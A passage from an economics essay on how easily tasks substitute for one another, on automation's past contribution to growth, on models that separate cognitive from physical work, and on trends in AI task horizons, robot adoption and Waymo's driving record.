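| Young | Capital and labour | American industries | 0.4–0.5 |
| Oberfield and Raval | Capital and labour | American manufacturing plants | 0.5–0.7 |
| Karabarbounis and Neiman | Capital and labour | Comparison of countries | 1.25 |
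| Humlum | Three groups of occupations | Danish firms | About 0.5 |
| Burstein and colleagues | Occupations | The American economy | Above 1 |
| Katz and Murphy | Workers with and without college | American wages | About 1.4 |
| Barnett | Remote and in-person tasks | The pandemic | 0.5–10 |

### Why tasks are harder to replace than workers

The elasticity between tasks, σ, can be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour. When wages rise, buyers cut back a little on the tasks that people do, and firms give some of those tasks to machines. The elasticity between capital and labour includes both responses, but σ includes only the first. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and capital per worker rises by 5%, so the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.5. If newly automated tasks account for 2 of those 5 percentage points, σ is 0.3.

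Jones and Tonetti conclude that estimates of σ between capital and labour set an upper limit on σ between tasks. Their reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how far below that limit σ between tasks lies, and the value they use has changed. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), their slides from January, used 0.5, and the March version of the paper uses 0.3. They released another version in May, and *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July blog post about the paper, gives 0.2.

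The same reasoning applies to types of worker. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2024), in *Tasks At Work*, explain that how easily one skill group can replace another depends on which tasks each group is relatively good at. A graduate and a school-leaver can both sell insurance, so employers can replace one with the other even if selling insurance is no substitute for repairing roofs. Katz and Murphy's estimate of 1.4 is therefore compatible with a σ between tasks well below 1.

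Elasticities also tend to be larger over longer periods. A restaurant whose wage bill jumps can do little in the first month except raise its prices. Within a few years it can refit its kitchen to need fewer staff, and its customers may have got used to ordering at a screen. The economy-wide elasticity also depends on the mix of firms. *Automation, Growth and Factor Shares* (Martinez, 2019) derives the elasticity between capital and labour from how widely firms differ in their degree of automation, so it can change as a technology spreads.

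### Automation in the United States since 1950

Jones and Tonetti use the task model to work out how much automation has contributed to American growth. They cover private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries from 1987 to 2017: computers and electronics, motor vehicles, retail, and publishing, which includes software.

They use official figures on output, inputs and income shares to calculate how fast the productivity of labour and of capital must each have grown. For private business, the results are 2.3% a year for labour and −1.0% for capital. Young also found that capital became less productive, though this seems absurd over seventy years in which machines improved. In the task model, the decline is a side effect of automation, which spreads machines over more tasks, with fewer for each, and concentrates workers on the remaining tasks.

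The next step is to remove this concentration effect from labour's 2.3%. It equals

x/(1 − σ),

where x is the fraction of the tasks still done by people that firms automate each year. ChatGPT's count of automated tasks makes x about 1.7% a year in private business. At σ = 0.3 the effect is 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percentage points, slightly more than the whole 2.3%. On this calculation, people became no better at the tasks they kept, and there was no general improvement in efficiency either. Improving machines must then account for all of the growth in TFP, which averaged 1.2% a year.

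In this calculation, Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks that remain. If firms mainly automated tasks that occupied few people, each step would free few workers and the concentration effect would be smaller. They defend the assumption by citing the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that what is hard for people tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Hard tasks take people many hours, so the tasks that suit machines best should also use a lot of labour. This is plausible for arithmetic and heavy lifting, and Jones and Tonetti note that researchers could test it.

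The measurement of x is less reliable, and Jones and Tonetti called it the "weak link" in their results in the January version of the paper. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry but used ChatGPT instead. They asked it to list 100 or more essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, such as attaching tyres or managing a car factory. They then asked what percentage of each task was automated in particular years, based on reputable empirical sources, and took a simple average across tasks. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

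These estimates imply that private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth, or about 1.0 percentage point a year, if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. For the four industries, the calculation assumes that new automation stops in 1987, so losses have less time to build up.

| Sector | Tasks automated per year (share of those left) | TFP growth per year | Growth lost at σ = 0.1 | At σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 |
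|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | 1.2% | 57% | 87% | 134% |
| Agriculture | 2.0% | 3.3% | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| Computers and electronics | 4.2% | 12.8% | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 1.7% | 48% | 57% | 74% |
| Retail | 1.6% | 1.7% | 37% | 50% | 73% |
| Publishing and software | 3.2% | 1.8% | 25% | 50% | 95% |

A loss above 100% means that TFP would have fallen. At σ = 0.2, the value in the July blog post, the loss for private business would be roughly 70%.

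These figures are lower bounds if the assumptions hold, but one assumption, that machines and people improve exactly as fast in the imaginary economy as in the real one, makes them larger. If firms could not have automated new tasks, inventors would presumably have put more effort into helping people do them, and less growth would have been lost. Jones and Tonetti recognise this and describe the exercise as accounting.

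Halving the automation rate weakens the result far more. With x at 0.85% and σ at 0.3, the concentration effect explains only 1.2 of labour's 2.3 points. The remaining 1.1 points could be ordinary improvement in how people work, which would be enough to explain nearly all TFP growth without any special contribution from machines. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in this case. But they put the minimum gap between the improvement of machines and of people at just 0.1 points a year, and capital's share of income was 42% at the end of the period, so the guaranteed loss is at most about 0.04 points a year, or 3% of TFP growth. Automation may still have mattered a great deal, but these data would no longer be enough to prove it. The result in the January slides, which set σ at 0.5, is less sensitive to the automation rate. Halving the rate lowers the loss from 134% to 45%.

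The same calculation also helps to judge σ. At σ = 0.75, the Jones and Tonetti slides imply that the productivity of people at their own tasks, together with general efficiency, fell by at least 4.3% a year. Over 73 years that is a fall of more than 95%, which is implausible. Even σ = 0.5 implies a fall of 0.9% a year, enough to halve productivity over the period. So if ChatGPT's count is about right, σ between tasks is probably below 0.5. If the true automation rate was half as high, σ = 0.5 gives growth of up to 0.7% a year, which is reasonable. An independent measurement of past automation would therefore also help to determine σ.

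### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus looked for evidence of easy substitution in the economy as a whole. He examined the idea that computing could improve so quickly, and replace other inputs so easily, that growth accelerates without limit. This might happen through demand, if people spend a growing share of their income on information goods as these get cheaper, which is the reverse of Baumol's pattern. It might also happen through supply, if information technology replaces workers and older kinds of capital. In his model, both routes require σ above 1.

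Each test is based on a change that should occur as a singularity approaches. On the demand side, spending should shift towards the goods whose productivity grows fastest. On the supply side, productivity and wages should grow faster and faster, the price of capital goods should fall faster and faster, and the capital stock should grow faster than output. Capital's share of income should rise, and so should information technology's share of the capital stock. Most of these tests failed. Only the two shares changed as predicted, and they were rising so slowly that Nordhaus still put any singularity many decades away.

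Later data give much the same results. Capital's share of income remains far from 100%, and computing's share has fallen since 2000. The Chicago Fed data show no clear shift of spending towards slow-improving industries, but Nordhaus's demand test requires a strong shift towards fast-improving ones. Productivity is the most likely exception. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a regularly updated review, judged in March 2026 that newly revised American figures were showing signs of gains from AI. However, a few years of faster productivity growth would not pass the test, because a one-time rise in the level of productivity would also produce them.

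The failed tests are good evidence that information technology had not become a substitute for everything else by about 2020. They are weaker evidence about the future, because growth in a task model can take off even with σ below 1 if machines eventually take over the last tasks. Most of Nordhaus's indicators could look normal until shortly before that point.

### Whether past estimates apply to AI

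In the task model, past estimates of σ don't become obsolete just because AI finds new ways of doing tasks that only people can do today. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and let people invent new procedures for them. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. Each new procedure makes machines more productive at tilling, but tilling remains just as necessary. If AI leads to a robot that can rewire a house, the automation rate changes in this framework, but σ can stay the same. The historical automation rate of 1.7% a year may therefore be a very poor guide to future automation.

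*Weak links and limits to economic growth* makes a similar point and further argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That is correct if machines do every task and the economy can build more of every kind of machine, because doubling the machines would then double output whatever the value of σ. But the post also predicts that energy and similar limits will hold growth back after 2030, and σ then determines how much. It also matters as long as people still do some of the essential tasks.

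Other inventions make a task unnecessary, as a video call can replace a business trip or a sensor an inspector's visit. Whether this counts as a higher σ depends on how one describes the task. The video call substitutes information for transport if the task is to carry people to a meeting, but if the task is to let people confer, machines have just become better at it. Estimates for broad groups of occupations include the workarounds that people found in the past, while a σ for narrowly defined tasks excludes them. AI could speed up the search for workarounds, so the higher values for broad groups are probably the better guide over several decades.

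Another difficulty is that most of the estimates come from modest differences in wages or machine prices, while AI could make some cognitive tasks a hundred times cheaper. The standard formula keeps σ constant over such a fall only because that simplifies the algebra. σ might fall if people make the easy replacements first and then find the rest too hard, or it might rise if they respond to the huge price gap by redesigning whole industries. Computing is the best precedent for a price fall this large, and new uses kept its share of income from collapsing.

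For the next five to ten years, values of about 0.3 to 0.7 between cognitive and physical work seem reasonable. Over 30 years, the upper half of that range is more likely, and a value near 1 is possible. The range is wide because, of these studies, only Barnett's exercise separates cognitive from physical work. Humlum's groups come closest of the others, but they still mix the two, since a factory technician both reads diagrams and tightens bolts.

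## Models that separate cognitive from physical work

Some economists model cognitive and physical work separately, although there is little evidence on σ between them. They expect AI to take over cognitive work much sooner than physical work, and averaging the two would hide the bottleneck.

### Where the line falls

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu divide the economy into a physical sector and an "intelligence" sector, which covers what other papers call cognitive work. They count work as physical if someone has to be bodily present to do it, however much thought it takes. Surgery, arguing a case in court and teaching in a classroom are therefore all physical. Older classifications, which sort jobs by whether they are manual or cognitive and whether they are routine, would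 group them with programming.

Many jobs combine cognitive and physical work. Teaching a school lesson, for example, requires written materials, which AI could produce, but also classroom management and hands-on activities, which need an adult in the room. By Epoch AI's count, the five most important tasks can all be done remotely in only about 13% of American occupations.

These models divide the economy this way because the price of AI is falling much faster than the price of robots. According to Kording and Marinescu, the price of having AI do a given task halves roughly every six months. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving about every 13 years.

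The size of the physical sector depends on the measure. Kording and Marinescu put it at 30% of workers, the share who need to use their feet or legs at work. They note that manual occupations also earn about 30% of pay, but those occupations don't include teachers or surgeons, whom Kording and Marinescu's definition places in the physical sector. Epoch AI's count of tasks implies a physical share of about two-thirds.

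### Why returns to intelligence level off

In robotics and neuroscience, an effector is anything that acts on the world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence makes effectors less wasteful, but once they are working at their physical limits, more intelligence adds nothing. *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, an essay for general readers by the same two authors, uses the example of a baseball batter. A cleverer batter would hit more balls, but some would still be out of reach or too fast.

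The model applies this to the whole economy. The physical sector combines labour with ordinary capital to produce P. The cognitive sector combines labour with AI capital, meaning computing power adjusted for better software, to produce I. AI can do a growing fraction of the cognitive tasks, but machines do not take over the physical jobs. Workers move freely between the sectors, and total output is

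Y = [τP^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−τ)I^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where τ is the weight of the physical sector. Kording and Marinescu set σ at 0.6, the middle of Oberfield and Raval's range for capital and labour, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour the cognitive one.

One more unit of I raises output by (1−τ)(Y/I)^(1/σ). As I grows, Y approaches a ceiling proportional to P. Near the ceiling, each doubling of I cuts the output gained from one more unit by more than two-thirds. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation.

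They also assume diminishing returns in the cognitive sector, so doubling its labour and AI capital raises I by only 92%. This slows the approach to the ceiling but does not cause it, since the value of I can still grow without limit.

Their evidence for saturation is less convincing than the logic. Among the top 3% of earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as pay rises, but differences between highly paid people are weak evidence about the effects of a thousandfold increase in cognitive work. Information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to growth, despite the enormous fall in the price of computing, but an input with a small share of costs would add only modestly to growth even at σ = 1, as the earlier calculation for transistors showed. Their evidence that chatbots saved 1.4% of work time across the American workforce dates from 2024, before AI systems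 could carry out long tasks alone.

The argument therefore depends mainly on the assumption that P is fixed. This is reasonable for a given factory over the next month, but much harder to justify for an economy over 20 years.

### Why wages may rise and then fall

Automating cognitive tasks has two opposite effects on wages. It raises output, which makes physical work more valuable, but it also sends workers into physical jobs, where they have to share the existing tools and buildings. Kording and Marinescu's baseline uses the same σ within the physical sector as between the sectors, and the wage is then proportional to

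(Y/L_P)^(1/σ),

where L_P is the number of physical workers. Wages therefore rise as long as output grows by a larger percentage than the physical workforce.

The path below comes from solving the model with their baseline values and both kinds of capital fixed. It starts at 15% because they estimate, very roughly, that information technology had already automated about 14% of cognitive tasks by 2018.

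| Cognitive tasks automated | Workers in physical jobs | Output (start = 1) | Wage (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 48% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 56% | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 71% | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 93% | 1.78 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.83 | 0.82 |

Wages hardly rise before they fall, because most of the gain came from automating the first 15% of tasks. By the end, everyone has a physical job and earns 18% less than at the start, although output is 83% higher.

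This pattern is a possibility, not a forecast. Kording and Marinescu chose τ = 0.2 and the weight of capital within the physical sector to illustrate a rise and fall in wages. With τ = 0.35, wages rise all the way to full automation, and the broader measures of physical work are a reason to prefer a higher τ. More physical capital also helps, so they suggest subsidising investment in sectors such as construction and hospitality. A more general prediction of their model, which economists can check, is that automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in cognitive jobs falls.

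### Simulations with growing AI capital

The fall in wages also depends on a fixed stock of AI, which is an odd assumption in a paper motivated by how fast AI is growing. Kording and Marinescu therefore run further simulations, in which AI takes over all cognitive tasks within five years while AI capital keeps doubling. The physical capital stock stays fixed. Solving their equations for the end of the fifth year gives these multiples of the starting level:

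| Cognitive and physical output | AI capital doubles every | AI capital | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ = 0.6) | 6 months | 1,024 times | 18 times | 7.2 times |
| Complements (σ = 0.6) | 24 months | 5.7 times | 11 times | 3.2 times |
| Substitutes (σ = 1.33) | 24 months | 5.7 times | 32 times | 1.2 times |

When cognitive and physical work are complements, wages never fall, even at the slower pace. If AI capital doubles every six months, output reaches 98% of its ceiling after five years, and wages then level off.

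When digital products can easily substitute for in-person work, output grows far more than when they can't, but workers gain much less. Digital products compete with the in-person work that people have moved into, so wages fall for a while before automation is complete. Afterwards, wages grow slowly but without limit. Kording and Marinescu conclude that easy substitution is bad for wages during the transition but good for them in the very long run.

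The multiples are too large to use as forecasts because the simulated economy starts with no automated cognitive work and workers change jobs without friction. But even with 15% of cognitive tasks already automated, output can still grow to almost six times its level at that point. The model supports Kording and Marinescu's argument against a singularity, but it is consistent with AI having large effects.

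Remote and in-person work can also start as substitutes and become complements as remote work grows more abundant. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* illustrates this with an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm, each of which needs the two kinds of work in almost fixed proportions. Buyers switch easily between the firms, so the overall elasticity of substitution (σ) between remote and in-person work starts at about 10. As remote work becomes abundant, both firms spend a growing share of their budgets on in-person work, and the overall σ falls below 1. In one version, output levels off at about 2.3 times its starting level. Evidence that the two substitute easily today, when the quantity of remote work has changed only modestly, therefore doesn't rule out a bottleneck later.

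### Restrepo's economy, in which computing power can do all work

Pascual Restrepo starts from the opposite assumption about physical work. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he asks what happens in the long run if artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. The amount of work of type ω done is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω),

where L(ω) is human labour, Q(ω) is the computing power assigned to the work, and α(ω) is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. Restrepo assumes that every α(ω) eventually becomes finite and that total computing power, Q, grows without limit.

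He then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can't grow forever unless either the amount of that work or the value of another unit of it also grows without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, and science. Work is supplementary if output can grow forever while both its amount and its value stay bounded. He suggests that crafts, hospitality, design and academic economics might be supplementary.

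In this model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated. If an essential task could be done only by people, the value of their work would rise without limit, because their number would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew. Replacing them with computing power has a finite cost, so it eventually becomes worthwhile. People may keep doing supplementary work permanently because its value never rises enough to justify automating it.

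If all work is a bottleneck, output ends up as

Y = A × (Q + H),

where H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Labour and computing power now simply add up, whatever the value of σ between tasks. Each worker earns A times the computing power that his or her work saves.

For example, suppose each unit of output needs one unit of accounting and one of plumbing. Replacing a unit of accounting takes 1 unit of computing power and replacing a unit of plumbing takes 10, so producing a unit of output without workers takes 11. There are 100 accountants and 100 plumbers, and without AI they produce 100 units of output. With 1,100 units of computing power, output is 200 and workers receive half of it. With 11,000, output is 1,100 and they receive 9%. In both cases a plumber earns 10/11 of a unit of output and an accountant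 1/11. Total wages are 100 units of output, the same as before AI, but they no longer grow with the economy.

Output therefore grows as fast as computing power in the long run, and labour's share of income tends to zero. If AI also does research, output grows faster, but its growth remains proportional to the growth of computing power. Restrepo finds no singularity unless computing power explodes.

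When computing power is scarce, automating more tasks becomes worthwhile only gradually, and wages change gradually too. When computing power is plentiful but better algorithms are still needed, each breakthrough can displace workers at once. Workers whose tasks machines still can't do can earn a large premium until the last of those tasks is automated.

Restrepo proves that total wages can't end up lower than in an economy without AI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But the proof holds only if labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. Otherwise, people in the zone would have to compete with machines for land and materials. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian's comment on the paper, *Discussion* (2025), adds that the proof compares full automation with none, so workers could still lose in moving from today's partly automated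 economy to a fully automated one.

The definition of Q poses a more serious problem for the question of bottlenecks. Restrepo recognises that some work is physical and, where appropriate, reinterprets Q as a bundle of computing power and energy that computers use to control machines. This in effect makes a plumbing robot's arm part of the computing supply. The past growth of computing is a poor guide to how fast such a bundle can grow, though Restrepo cites it as a reason to expect Q to become abundant. Thompson and colleagues also argue that scarce materials such as rare earths could limit growth even with AGI, and that the growth of computing power needs its own explanation.

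### The effect of costlier physical automation

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) assumes that physical work takes much more computing power to automate than cognitive work (a higher α). In this model, workers keep a positive share of income permanently if some essential physical task can never be automated. Otherwise, they keep it only until there is enough computing power to automate physical work.

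In his numerical example, replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ computing operations, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10²¹, ten million times as many. The workforce supplies a billion hours a year. Computing power starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by 22% annually. Cognitive work becomes fully automatable after 11.5 years, when computing power has grown tenfold, and physical work after 92 years, when computing power has grown a hundred-million-fold. For the 80 years in between, labour's share of income is about one-half.

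These dates depend on how fast computing power grows. At a continuous growth rate g, computing power takes (ln M)/g to grow by a factor of M, so faster growth shortens both waits by the same proportion.

| Growth of computing power | Cognitive work automatable | Physical work automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 22% a year (Bara) | 11.5 years | 92 years |
| Doubles every year | 3.3 years | 27 years |
| Doubles every 6 months | 1.7 years | 13 years |

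The ten-million-fold gap in computing requirements is also the largest that the estimates Bara quotes allow. They range from 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations for cognitive tasks and from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for physical ones, so the gap could be as small as a hundredfold. With a hundredfold gap, physical automation would come 23 years after cognitive automation at his growth rate, or less than seven years after it if computing power doubles yearly. However, a billion hours is the work of only about 500,000 people. A workforce of 160 million would raise both thresholds 320-fold, which would delay each date by about eight years if computing power doubles yearly.

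Bara's example also mixes up its units. He puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10²² operations a year, but the estimate he starts from is per second, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds. With the error corrected, the world passed his threshold for cognitive work long ago and is within a factor of about three of his threshold for physical work. AI has not automated either kind of work, so the example can't be used to predict when it will. Algorithms, robot bodies and the cost of installing them must be holding automation back, and the calculation includes none of these.

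Labour keeps half of income because σ is set to 1. The same assumption keeps output growing at half the rate of computing power, or about 10% a year, throughout the 80 years. With σ below 1, the physical workers' share of income would approach 100%, and growth would slow towards zero if physical productivity and the workforce were constant. σ therefore affects the size of the bottleneck at least as much as the date on which robots arrive does.

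Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, instead separate physical actions, which machines perform, from instructions, which people or AI give. Once AI can give all essential instructions, computers and robots become the bottleneck. They accept that manual work may take longer to automate than cognitive work, so a shortage of robots could temporarily favour manual workers. But robots can be accumulated, unlike the human workforce in Kording and Marinescu's model, so a shortage of them limits how fast output can grow without permanently capping it.

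### Redesigning work to need fewer hands

All these models assume that the physical tasks are fixed. Critics object that AI could redesign production to need less physical work, or at least less of the kind that is hard to automate. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* uses American data on occupations to classify the tasks in an economy devoted to building more machines, chips and power plants. More than half of the tasks either become unnecessary once machines do the work or could be done remotely. Another 6% consist of operating vehicles and other machines, and 8% of looking at or measuring things. Only 33% need movement and manual dexterity.

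Engineers can often avoid the need for dexterity too. A robot can apply a bead of sealant where a worker would press a gasket into place, and automatic screwdriving stations can detect a crossed thread from the resistance. The essay also points out that people with simple split-hook prostheses farm, weld and work in construction, so an intelligent worker can do a lot without a dexterous hand. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* likewise argues that AI capable of cognitive work could also do physical work, because the necessary machinery is relatively easy to build.

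AI could also get more out of human workers. *The industrial explosion* suggests that AI-directed labour might raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run organisations, and the rest mainly from having more people in physical jobs. This estimate is the product of several optimistic guesses, and the essay describes the gain as one-time. But even half that gain would considerably raise Kording and Marinescu's ceiling, which is proportional to physical output.

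The reply is that redesign moves the physical bottleneck but does not remove it, because a car still needs steel, energy and machines, however well designed the production line is. Some of the remaining work is also hard to automate. No machine yet assembles a complete wire harness, because cables are floppy and the variants are nearly unique. Repairs are difficult because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places. Field work and maintenance make up half of the manual work in the essay's classification, or about a sixth of all tasks. The essay quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubts that today's humanoid robots will learn human dexterity without a comparable sense of touch.

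Redesign can raise output greatly even if that last sixth stays with people. If it accounted for a sixth of costs, the earlier formulas for free tasks imply that output would double at σ = 0.3 and rise sixfold at σ = 0.5, even if nobody changed jobs. If all the freed labour and capital moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise 13-fold at σ = 0.3 and 36-fold at σ = 0.5.

However, these tasks belong to an economy with almost no consumer services. People would still want nurses, teachers and waiters, and GDP includes spending on their services. Designing a better factory also doesn't replace the existing one. Körding and Marinescu note that American manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average to complete, so even an excellent design would take years to spread through industry unless construction became much faster.

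## How fast cognitive and physical automation are advancing

Physical work will hold back output for as long as robots lag behind AI that works through a computer. In Kording and Marinescu's model, robots never catch up, while Bara's equations allow a lag of anywhere from a few years to most of a century. Data on current machines narrow this range somewhat, although no single measure covers both physical and computer-based work.

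### Longer tasks at lower prices

The best-known measure of progress in automating cognitive work is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each one takes skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds on half of the tasks, though the model itself may need only minutes.

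*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

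The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The times are least reliable for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, and estimated the rest.

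Some doublings are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of the trend somewhat less impressive, but the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago, and difficulty rises steadily with length after that.

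Models do worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of task, with the agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

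*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such data to attack forecasts that extend METR's trend. One such forecast gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success in September, 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's real work. Naam makes a good case that the forecast level is too high, but the OpenAI figures are more mixed on growth. Agents in October did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than agents in March did on tasks half as long, so the length of task that agents complete about one time in four more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success, and employers who want to leave agents unsupervised will care more about that figure.

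Part of the gap comes from how people train and grade these models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Cognitive automation therefore has a large lead in work with clear answers and a smaller one elsewhere.

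Prices are also falling quickly, though not as fast as horizons are rising. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the computing power needed for a fixed level of capability halves in less than five months, even without cheaper chips. This is roughly consistent with Kording and Marinescu's estimate that the price of a given AI task halves every six months.

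### Robots in factories and beyond

The number of robots is growing far more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that 5 million industrial robots are in use, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed just over 600,000 in 2025, and the IFR forecasts 655,000 for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029. It therefore expects installations to grow by about 7% a year after 2026, more slowly than in 2025, rather than take off.

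China accounts for 59% of the world's industrial robot installations. It installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 20% more than the year before, while installations fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China's growth is expected to slow to 5–10% a year through 2029.

The robots themselves are not very expensive. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values installations at a record $16.7 billion, or roughly $30,000 per robot. Yet most factories own few of them. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) gives a world average of 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 1,066 in South Korea. If the stock keeps growing by 9% a year and factory employment stays constant, the world will take about 23 years to reach South Korea's present density using machines already on the market.

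Robot shipments are growing faster outside factories. Shipments of professional service robots rose by 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. Shipments of humanoid robots, which are designed to work in places built for people, are growing faster still, but estimates vary widely. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives counts ranging from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites a count of nearly 25,000 by the research firm IDC. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese industry report that puts the country's shipments above 40,000.

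Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for Chinese humanoid robot shipments in all of 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026). If the highest count is right, even the new forecast is probably too low.

The table expresses these trends, and the robot prices that Kording and Marinescu report, as changes over one year.

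| Measure | Change in one year |
|---|---|
| Length of task that AI completes half the time | 10 times as long |
| Price of having AI do a given task | Falls by 75% |
| Humanoid robots shipped | 4 to 5 times as many |
| Professional service robots shipped | 24% more |
| Industrial robots installed | 11% more |
| Industrial robots in use | 9% more |
| Price of an industrial robot | Falls by 5% |

Humanoids are the only robots whose shipments are growing at close to the pace of AI, and they are growing from a very small base. The robots that ship may also do little useful work. The Chinese industry report claims that the sector has moved beyond small trials into routine use, but Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, describes makers using their robots on trial factory lines. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August, exhibitors showed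 humanoids sorting smartphones on a conveyor belt and inspecting a power facility.

Robot learning has nonetheless changed what machines can do. Systems that learn from recordings of people operating robots by remote control can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, as AI Frontiers notes, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Older robots could not handle a shirt that lay differently each time. But robots need to succeed consistently. A robot that gets 99% of its movements right will complete a job of 100 movements without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it will do so 90% of the time. Programmers can use an agent that fails half of its attempts if a test catches the failures and trying again is easy, but a robot that breaks a plate cannot undo the damage by trying again.

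### What Waymo's record adds

Driverless cars have already had to meet this standard on public roads. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

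Driving shows that a machine can do a difficult physical job in a crowded, changing environment, and do it more safely than people. But driving is relatively easy to automate because the car touches almost nothing, the road has markings and rules, and stopping is often safe when the software can't interpret a situation. A robot that lifts patients or repairs boilers has to use force on people or objects it may never have encountered before.

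In November 2026 several Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure in California, and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

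The crash statistics are compatible with the suspension because most of the 270 million miles were ordinary driving. A car can be excellent at that and still misread a situation that almost any human driver would understand. Regulators and customers react strongly to such mistakes, so a robot may have to be much better than people on average before anyone lets it work everywhere.

### Moravec's paradox

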